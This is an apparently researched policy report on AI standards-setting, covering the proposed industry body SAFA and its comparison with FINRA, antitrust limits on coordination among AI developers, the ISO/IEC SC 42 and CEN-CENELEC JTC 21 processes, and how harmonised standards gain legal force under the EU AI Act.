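Outside frontier safety, the companies share their coalitions with many more organisations. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with academics and campaigners. In 2023 it published a voluntary framework on synthetic media, which asks those who make or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video to disclose that they are AI-generated. The BBC and the Chinese-owned TikTok were early supporters. But a broad membership doesn't guarantee influence over the companies. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in 2020 because it had seen no evidence that the discussions changed what companies did.

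MLCommons began with speed tests for AI hardware, and Alibaba had a seat on its founding board. In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark developed with a Singaporean foundation that promotes AI testing. The benchmark uses thousands of prompts covering 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret so that developers can't train for them. Other AI models judge the answers, and the chatbot receives one of five grades. AILuminate covers everyday harms better than the catastrophic ones that concern the Frontier Model Forum, partly because nobody wants to publish realistic test questions about making weapons.

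The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, has produced a specification for recording where a piece of media came from. A camera or image generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin, and editing software can add entries. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. But anyone can remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot, so a missing record proves nothing. The BBC and the British chip designer Arm were among the founders in 2021, and Sony later joined the steering committee, which also includes OpenAI.

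The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common way for AI applications to connect to outside data and tools. Rival companies had already adopted it when Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Such a donation reassures competitors that the inventor can't change the rules to suit itself. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) notes that the eight founding members at the top level paid $350,000 each. All eight are American, though European companies such as SAP and Ericsson joined at a lower level.

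A newer body, the Appia Foundation, is the most international of the group. It plans to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check, so that a buyer in one country can rely on an assessment from another. Nine of the 13 members that the Linux Foundation (2026) named at the June launch, including Siemens, Schneider Electric and Mitsubishi Electric, have their headquarters outside the United States. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are the only frontier developers on that list. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia as a way for national institutions to trust one another's work. Appia has not yet produced much of what it has announced.

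Coordination is broadest where a standard helps products work together or helps a supplier sell abroad, and narrowest on frontier safety. Few companies build frontier models, and those that do have security reasons not to tell foreign rivals how their safeguards fail. Any safety standard from the Frontier Model Forum would start as an American document, even if it were meant to be global.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

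In his June testimony, Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, which he thought would be faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, fellow founding members of the Forum, on a new self-regulatory body, an idea that came from Hassabis's July proposal. The talks started before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

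On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the group, tentatively called SAFA, was expected to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea after a draft executive order stalled.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report by 李, gives the most detailed list of SAFA's intended tasks. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also work out how the companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. That last task matters because many of those commitments are so vague that nobody can say whether a company has broken them.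 More precise commitments would make failures visible even if SAFA could not punish them.

Whether SAFA would test models itself was still undecided. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Some members of SAFA's working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted additional tests. OpenAI has publicly called for a stronger CAISI. A government office can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and does not depend on the companies for its income, but an industry body can pay far higher salaries and buy far more computing power. For that reason, Hassabis argued that funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry. Nobody had settled whose result would count if CAISI and SAFA tested the same model and disagreed.

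The names under discussion show how small this field is. 李 reported that the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject unusually well, but METR would be an obvious candidate for certification as an auditor, and Christiano would have ties to a developer, a government tester and the body that sets standards for both. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

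Membership was unsettled too. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. The enforcement powers were also still missing as of 28 September, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). No later report had filled these gaps by early December 2026, so SAFA is best regarded as a plan with a name, a working group and a target date.

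### What SAFA would lack compared with FINRA

SAFA is modeled on the brokerage regulator FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority) and could closely resemble it in having private staff and funding from its members. The differences are in the surrounding law.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the Securities Exchange Act | None |
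| Membership | Compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public | Terms undecided; no law would require a developer to join |
| Approval of rules | FINRA files its rules with the SEC, which approves the major ones and can suspend others | No government oversight planned |
| Fines | FINRA can fine firms and individuals | Undecided; would depend on a contract with each member |
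| Expulsion | An expelled firm must generally leave the business | Undecided; an expelled developer could keep releasing models |

A private body could reproduce part of the middle column by contract. Developers could agree to let inspectors in, to pay a fixed sum for each breach and to accept an independent panel's decisions. They could also deposit money in advance so that SAFA would not have to sue for it. But they could not use a contract to oblige anyone else to sign.

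FINRA's fines show why that duty matters. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had no authority to sue in court to collect them. Firms that want to stay in business pay anyway, because FINRA can suspend or expel a firm that doesn't, and federal law then keeps it out of the market. Without compulsory membership, a company facing a large fine would compare it with what it would lose by resigning. An AI developer that resigned might suffer some embarrassment and lose a few contracts, while staying could mean months of delay to a product worth billions. SAFA's penalties would therefore work best for minor breaches.

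Government supervision also limits FINRA. A firm can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts how much government power a private body may exercise alone. If Congress ever gave SAFA the power to keep a model off the market, it would have to put a public agency above SAFA. The SEC employs thousands of people, and CAISI would need to grow a good deal before it could supervise SAFA in the same way.

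SAFA could get some leverage without a statute if large customers, insurers or cloud providers insisted on its certificate. A developer would then lose sales by leaving. That would be closer to compulsory membership than a pledge is, but it would depend on buyers who may care more about price and performance.

### When rivals agree on limits

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to the coordination Amodei proposed is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, chiefly those to fix prices or restrict output, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by whether they harm competition more than they help it.

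SAFA's tasks carry very different risks under this law. A common form for reporting incidents restricts nobody's sales. Qualifications for auditors are riskier, since they can shut out a competent auditor or raise a rival's costs. An agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model, or to stop at a capability ceiling, comes closest to restricting output, because the companies would jointly hold back a better product. The government could prosecute, and customers who thought they had paid more or received less could sue for three times their losses.

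The companies would reply that they were preventing a catastrophe, but American courts have been unreceptive to such arguments. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, reasoning that if competition in some field is dangerous, Congress must make the exception. A court might well view a narrow AI testing rule more favourably than a ban on bidding. But a general claim that competition makes AI unsafe is very close to the argument the Court rejected.

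Official approval also gives companies little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of and tolerated their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. According to 李, the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus on standards before it got further involved. Such encouragement makes a federal prosecution less likely while the same administration is in office, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

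Companies that coordinate across borders also face other countries' laws. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be agreeing to be more cautious, but the case shows that an agreement about the pace of technical progress can be a cartel even if it does not involve prices.

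Several legal routes lead around the problem, and each asks something different of the government:

- The companies can ask for a law. Joint lobbying is generally immune from antitrust claims, and once a statute imposes a waiting period, obeying it is not a conspiracy.
- Congress can exempt particular conduct. In 2015 it did so, for a limited term, for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act also provides a defence for voluntary agreements that the government itself sponsors and supervises for national defence.
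- The Justice Department can review a plan and state whether it currently intends to challenge it. This takes no new law, but private plaintiffs can still sue.
- A body can use an open standards procedure. Under a 2004 statute, organisations with open participation, a balance of interests, due process and appeals face lower damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of their standards. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part.
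- Each developer can decide alone whether to adopt a published standard. This is the safest course legally, and it gives up the mutual assurance that was the purpose of an agreement to slow down.

The Frontier Model Forum has mostly kept to low-risk activities. It said publicly that its system for sharing information ensures antitrust compliance, yet four months later Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. If companies are unsure whether they may share warnings about jailbreaks, they must be even less sure whether they may jointly pause training. FINRA avoids much of this problem because the SEC supervises it under a statute, and courts have held that securities regulation can displace antitrust law where the two conflict. SAFA's founders would give up both the power to compel rivals and the best protection against being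 sued by them if they went ahead without government oversight.

### Developers outside the room

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would protect. 李 reported that some people in the industry worried that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

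A standard's requirements can exclude a competitor just as membership rules can, even if the competitor attends every meeting. For example, a standard might require developers to monitor every user for misuse and to withdraw a model within a day if testers find a serious flaw. A company that serves its model from its own computers could comply, but one that has released the weights could not, however careful it was before the release, because it no longer controls the copies.

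Such a requirement can still be legitimate. The loss of control is a real difference between the two kinds of release, and Meserole warned the House subcommittee that open models trained on the outputs of stronger ones can carry over dangerous abilities without the safeguards. But a rule meant for safety and a rule meant to protect a closed company's sales could contain the same words. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the rule sets a required result, such as a maximum level of help with building a weapon, or prescribes a method that only closed models can use. An open model that never learned the dangerous material could satisfy the first kind of rule.

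The Supreme Court decided a comparable dispute in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that a private fire-safety association would approve plastic pipe in its model code, which many states and cities routinely adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote the proposal down. The Court held that the steel makers could not claim antitrust immunity by describing their campaign as an attempt to influence legislation. It reasoned that private standard-setting deserves trust only if the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

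By that test, the INCITS project on frontier AI has an advantage over SAFA because it was open to objectors from the start. SAFA's founders could still give open-model developers, foreign companies and independent scientists votes on its standards. The order of events reported so far suggests otherwise, with three closed-model developers writing the first rules and other companies becoming subject to them once their models are good enough to compete.

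## How international committees write AI standards

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum decide among themselves what it publishes, whereas countries hold the votes at ISO and the IEC. Companies still supply many of the people who write the texts of the two organisations' joint committee on AI, which has run since 2017.

The members of the committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as DIN for Germany and ANSI, a private non-profit, for the United States. Participating members vote on drafts, while observing members can follow the work and comment. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members. ANSI also runs the secretariat. Outside organisations, including the OECD, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, have access to the committee's documents, according to ISO, but they have no vote.

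### From a proposal to a published standard

A standard usually starts when a national body sends the committee an outline. The members vote on whether to take it up, and at least five of them must promise to provide experts. Those experts form a working group, where they speak for themselves rather than their countries, and a convenor judges when they agree. National bodies then comment on a committee draft. The committee seeks consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important interest still firmly opposes a substantial point, even if some members remain dissatisfied.

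The main vote comes at the enquiry stage and lasts 12 weeks. Under the traditional rule, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO (2026) describes the rule more simply as approval by at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. If the experts then make technical changes, there is a final vote with the same thresholds.

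Microsoft's file format for Office documents failed both parts of the traditional test in September 2007, when it won 53% of the participating members' votes and 26% of all votes went against it. After revisions it passed in 2008, with 75% in favour and 14% against.

ISO usually estimates that the whole process takes about three years. Much of that time is spent waiting. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that SC 42's draft on how AI systems should log events was registered with ISO's central office on 17 September 2025. Translation took two months, and the vote then ran until 10 February 2026, nearly five months after registration. The committee's output has still grown, from six standards at the end of 2020 to 45 by spring 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

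In May, Rossi's *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (2026) announced that ISO and IEC would share one rulebook from 5 October. The shared rulebook simplifies the procedures, but ISO/IEC's *Directives, Part 1* (2026) keeps the same sequence of stages.

The IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also write international AI standards. The IEEE works through its own members instead of national delegations. It adopted an early framework on AI ethics in 2015 and had developed about 20 AI standards by 2024, but most of its participants are American. The ITU is a United Nations agency, so governments take part more directly. Critics quoted in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) say its procedures are too weak to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies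 have left.

### ISO/IEC 42001, from draft to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is probably SC 42's best-known standard. ISO's rules for management standards require a proposer to justify the need for a new one, and the text must follow a common structure, which ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security also use. SC 42 published the standard in December 2023, after roughly three years of work. The editor was a Microsoft employee, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

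An organisation that wants to meet the standard first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It adopts an AI policy and makes specific people responsible for carrying it out. It has to assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls to reduce those risks, and justify leaving out any of the 38 controls in the standard's annex. It must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, keep records, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results.

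Private certification companies, not ISO, issue the certificates. A certifier reads the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard that sets out what certifiers must know and do, came out only later that year, as ETUC noted, so the first auditors worked from more general rules and drafts.

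The auditor looks for gaps between the standard, the company's procedures and its conduct. For example, a developer's procedure might require a senior manager to approve every release after reading the test results. The auditor will record a fault if an approval is missing, but may have nothing to record if the manager read alarming results, judged the risk acceptable under the company's own criteria and signed. The standard does not specify a test for dangerous capabilities or a level of danger that a model must not exceed.

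The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement, but the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which here means the organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said the ISO definition would have allowed a company to weigh human rights against profit.

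The European committee wrote a different standard for the Act, after an argument that delayed the work by more than a year. It is also adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard. Its national members approved that proposal by 21 votes to none, with five abstentions. This was a partial defeat for the companies, because their preferred text remained in use but did not become the test of compliance with the Act.

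### Who takes part

Neither ISO nor the IEC publishes a count of SC 42's experts by employer. In ANSI's *Speaking the same AI language starts with standardization* (2022), the committee's chair said that academics, regulators, ethicists and lawyers had joined the technologists on its terminology standard, and that 35 countries voted on the draft. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that Big Tech supplied nearly all the committee's participants. The Observatory's most recent figures for ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

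Experts can be registered in a working group without taking part in its work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* marks several of India's experts as having stopped responding.

Better figures exist for JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 and that now writes the standards for the AI Act. Many of its experts also work in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 of its participants.

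| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The last row covers everyone outside the four categories, presumably including public officials and staff of standards bodies. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

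CEN and CENELEC keep the list of participants confidential, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom colleagues named in posts or conference programmes. It couldn't confirm every membership. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least a quarter of them. The count may well contain too many consultants, because they can win clients by mentioning a seat on the committee and so have more reason to do it than civil servants. Corporate Europe Observatory itself saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises membership.

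The European Commission's official replies are not quite consistent. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society had far more experts on this committee than on those for other product-safety laws. Thirteen months later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited an internal questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

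The corporate share may depend heavily on how one classifies consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted the 24 consultants in its sample as independents, the sample would be only 38% corporate. Consultants don't have to reveal their clients, so outsiders can't tell which count is more accurate.

National bodies cast the votes that decide whether a standard is adopted, and industry is well represented on their committees too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies held more than half the seats on the French and British AI committees and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries give much the same opinion at a meeting, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

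This problem predates AI standards. During the dispute over standardizing Microsoft's file format, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee just before its vote. Sweden's standards body annulled the result, officially because one participant had voted twice.

Drafting may give companies more influence than voting does. An official on one national AI committee estimated that 20 people really followed the work and at most five wrote the text. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, and a company can submit its internal policy. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A company's practice can therefore enter an international standard without first going through a joint pledge or an industry body.

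Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral and relied heavily on anonymous interviews, but some of its evidence is on the record, including the committee chair's remark that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits. Civil society also has some representation, since an association of small businesses leads the JTC 21 group that writes the risk and quality standards, and European trade unions have liaison status with SC 42. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in the Commission's oversight but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

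### Whose companies get their way

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked why some countries' firms do better than others when a private body sets one standard for the world. A firm whose preferred design loses may have to rebuild its products, which can cost a lot. They found that how well a country's own standards system fitted the international body mattered more than market size or technical merit.

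ISO and the IEC expect each country to present one position. In a country with a single, hierarchical standards system, firms learn of proposals early and settle their differences at home, so the country's delegation has clear instructions. Most European countries worked this way. In the United States, hundreds of competing organisations wrote standards, and ANSI had little control over them. American firms often learned of an international project too late to change it. In Büthe and Mattli's survey of American and European firms, the European firms reported more success with product standards.

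Accounting rules offer a useful comparison. The United States had one dominant accounting standard-setter, while the French and German systems fit less well with the international board, and American firms did well. Since the United States was just as large in both fields, size alone couldn't explain why its firms did better in accounting.

Kerry (2024) explains in *Small Yards, Big Tents* that the main powers still organise standard-setting differently. In the United States, industry leads, and the government mostly convenes meetings and takes part like any other interested party. In Europe's co-regulatory system, the Commission can ask private committees to write a standard that supports a law, though only about 20% of European standards come from such requests. In China, a state agency and the ministries organise the work under the Communist Party's leadership, and companies do most of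 the drafting.

The little evidence available doesn't show that European and Chinese firms do well in SC 42 and American ones badly, as Büthe and Mattli's account would suggest. An American body runs SC 42's secretariat, although Europeans hold most of the secretariats in ISO and the IEC. The United States also has a single channel for AI, the INCITS committee that prepares its position for SC 42. Participants told Kerry that Chinese attempts to game international committees have mostly failed because the process weeds out weak proposals. They had invested years in that process, so they may have judged it generously.

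A bigger difficulty is that the theory ties each firm to one home country. Microsoft staff have regularly led at least three national delegations in Europe, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. SC 42's secretariat is American, but the same investigation identified its chair as a vice-president in the research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company. The mechanism in the book still looks right, since companies do win arguments in committees through early information and an organised voice. But a company with offices in a dozen countries can arrange both for itself. No comparable survey of AI companies seems to exist, so this is an inference from who holds which seats.

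### Why frontier safety fits the process badly

SC 42 published its standard on AI terms in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Three years later, at the end of 2025, its members approved an amendment to cover generative AI, as ETUC reported, and were already planning another for AI agents. ISO and IEC committees typically revise a standard every five years. They can start sooner, but they depend on members to propose the work.

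Delay does little harm to a management standard, because "keep records of your tests" is sound advice for any generation of models. A safety standard with a numerical threshold becomes outdated much faster, and could be out of date before the final vote closes.

The science is also unsettled. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a plan that listed shared testing practices among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards, and methods for interpreting what goes on inside a model among those that needed more research. Even testing is only partly ready, and a premature standard could make matters worse. If a standard gave testers two days to get a dangerous answer out of a model, but a determined attacker would spend two months, a developer could be certified for passing a test that was too easy.

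In late 2025, SC 42 was addressing these subjects through work on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on a framework for reporting AI incidents. Such documents can specify who should test, what they should record and whom they should tell. Defining the threshold for danger is harder, because the people who know most about it work for a handful of companies and government offices, and few of SC 42's members have any such experts.

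A draft standard goes to dozens of national bodies, including those of rival powers, and the public can usually comment on it. This openness gives the standard much of its legitimacy, but test questions about biological weapons can't safely circulate that widely. A committee could publish the test method and keep the questions secret, as examination boards do, but most members would then have to vote for a test without seeing its questions.

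### Faster routes

ISO and the IEC already publish documents with lighter requirements than a full standard. A technical specification can cover a subject that is still developing, and a workshop agreement comes from an open meeting without the usual series of national votes. Their rules also let recognised outside organisations submit a finished text for adoption. If it qualified, a body such as SAFA could in principle write a standard quickly and then seek international status for it. That would save years of drafting, but objectors would not see the text until the body had settled most of it.

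Europe has tried to speed up the normal procedure. By autumn 2025 the draft on risk management had drawn more than 1,300 comments, and several standards for the AI Act were badly late. In October the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work allowed drafts that pass the enquiry vote to skip the final vote. It also asked for small groups of active experts to finish the six most delayed texts. Some of the committee's experts objected. Small groups work faster, but they favour participants who can spare someone full-time, mostly large companies.

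*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes a larger role in standards work for AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models. The institutes have their own technical staff, unlike most ministries, and they don't rely on income from selling standards, as ISO and the IEC partly do. The paper compares three groups of countries in which the institutes could work. The first is the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, ten countries and the EU.

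| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's broad membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements. By these ratings, the group best able to write a threshold quickly is also the one whose threshold the rest of the world has least reason to accept. The paper suggests using all three groups, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. Institutes could also help with secrecy, since a government office can hold confidential test questions and check that a public standard describes the test accurately. Both roles require well-staffed institutes, and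 some of the people planning SAFA already doubt that the American one, CAISI, has the resources to test models, let alone write standards for them.

Governments could also write the most contested texts themselves. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should take over digital standards that provoke serious political disagreement and issue them as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Kerry wants the Commission to use that power sparingly, because consensus committees are usually better informed and quicker to adapt than governments. His argument is stronger for data formats than for the AI Act, where the committees have been late and the disputed questions include how much discrimination a system may produce. The Commission told the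 Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage but might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards.

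## How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A voluntary standard acquires legal force only when a public authority attaches a consequence to it. Authorities can presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the law, accept following it as a defence, make it compulsory, write it into purchasing contracts, or agree by treaty to base their regulations on it. The EU relies mainly on the presumption of compliance. Ignoring a standard from JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, does not by itself break the Act.

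### From a legal duty to a presumption

Since 1985 the EU has tried to keep its product laws short by setting "essential requirements" in legislation and leaving the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For instance, Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't explain how to measure that.

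The European Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request. For the AI Act, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity (European Commission, *General FAQ*). JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers by early 2026, according to the Commission. They explain the Act and point out problems, but they don't vote or draft, and the Commission says it has no power over technical content that meets the legal requirements. Officials may have more influence in practice. Committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had weighed in on drafts that didn't fit the Act, though confidentiality made this hard to verify (*European standardization in flux*, 2026).

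The finished text goes back to the Commission, which checks whether its requirements are clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. In February 2025 a dozen officials tried these checks on all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

If a standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to articles of the Act. A provider that follows those clauses then has a presumption of conformity with those articles, and an authority that disagrees has to disprove it. The standard has no such effect before publication. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose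 models gives no such presumption.

### The provider of a system that ranks job applicants

The Act classes software that reads CVs and ranks applicants as high-risk, so a company selling it will need to manage risks, examine its data for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system. The company assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the product, with no need for an outside assessor. A national authority can later inspect the company and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

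The harmonised standard EN 18286 already covers part of this work by setting out the quality management system that Article 17 requires. If the company follows it, an inspector who finds the procedures inadequate must show that they fall short of Article 17 despite the standard, or that the company didn't really follow it. Without the standard, the company would have to persuade the inspector that its own procedures were good enough, and might have to do so again in another country.

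A standard could make a bigger difference for bias. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, making the women's rate 80% of the men's. American agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, and this product would be exactly at that threshold. The AI Act sets no such number, so the company must choose a measure and defend it. Its choice matters because the gap might shrink or grow if it compared only equally qualified applicants. A harmonised standard could specify which groups to compare, how large a sample to use and what to do about a gap. But if it let the provider decide what gap is acceptable, the presumption of conformity would protect the company's method without settling whether the product treats women fairly.

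The presumption is also limited to the AI Act, so a woman the software ranked too low could still sue the employer under discrimination law.

The effect is stronger for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can generally choose to assess its own system. Otherwise, it must use an independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. Applying standards written by a private committee can therefore exempt a provider from outside assessment before the system goes on sale.

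### Where Europe could adopt international texts

JTC 21 could draw on international standards because the Vienna Agreement with ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement with the IEC allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt them with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee, had published or was developing by November 2025. About 20 of these overlapped with JTC 21's programme and were marked as contributing to harmonised standards.

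Vocabulary is easy to share, and Europe adopted the ISO/IEC standard on AI terms in 2023. Methods for recording events are also fairly easy to share, because a log entry needs a time and a description no matter whom it is meant to protect.

Risk management is different because ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the company's objectives. Suppose the ranking software wrongly rejects 200 older applicants a year, and the company expects complaints to cost it €10,000 and a repair to cost €500,000. Under that definition, the company could defend leaving the fault alone. Under the AI Act, it can't justify the fault by the money it saves, which is why JTC 21 had to write EN 18286.

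An ISO/IEC specification describes ways to reduce unwanted bias, and a European standard can reuse these methods. But how much bias may remain is an ethical question, and Hennessy and Mügge doubt that standards bodies have the expertise to answer it.

Adopting an international text also means accepting the process used to write it. European trade unions and small-business representatives have a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees, but some ISO and IEC committees have refused to admit the same organisations, even as non-voting liaisons.

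### Two missed deadlines and the digital omnibus

The Commission sent its first request before the AI Act was final, and the work fell behind almost from the start.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| Spring 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, due in August 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the digital omnibus |
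| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce the publication of EN 18286 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal carries the reference to EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

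A presentation from the Council of the EU projected delivery of the standards in the second half of 2026. Even on that schedule, companies would have received them at about the time they had to comply with the law.

The omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in regulated products. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards or other support was ready, and no later than two backstop dates, as CMS's law-firm commentary *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. Slowing down the standards committee would therefore have delayed the duties. Parliament and the Council turned the backstops into fixed dates, which removed the incentive to stall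 but also gives companies the full postponement even if every standard arrives early.

For some products the postponement will last much longer. A company that first sells its ranking software before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it changes the design significantly. Software changes often, so this exemption may end quickly, although there will be arguments about which changes are significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

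EN 18286 is the only standard for the Act known to have reached the Official Journal by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "This standard changes everything". That seems overstated, because the standard covers one article, whose duties won't apply for another year. The draft on cybersecurity went out for comment and voting in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date. Neither drafts nor the general standards that Europe has adopted from ISO give a presumption of conformity.

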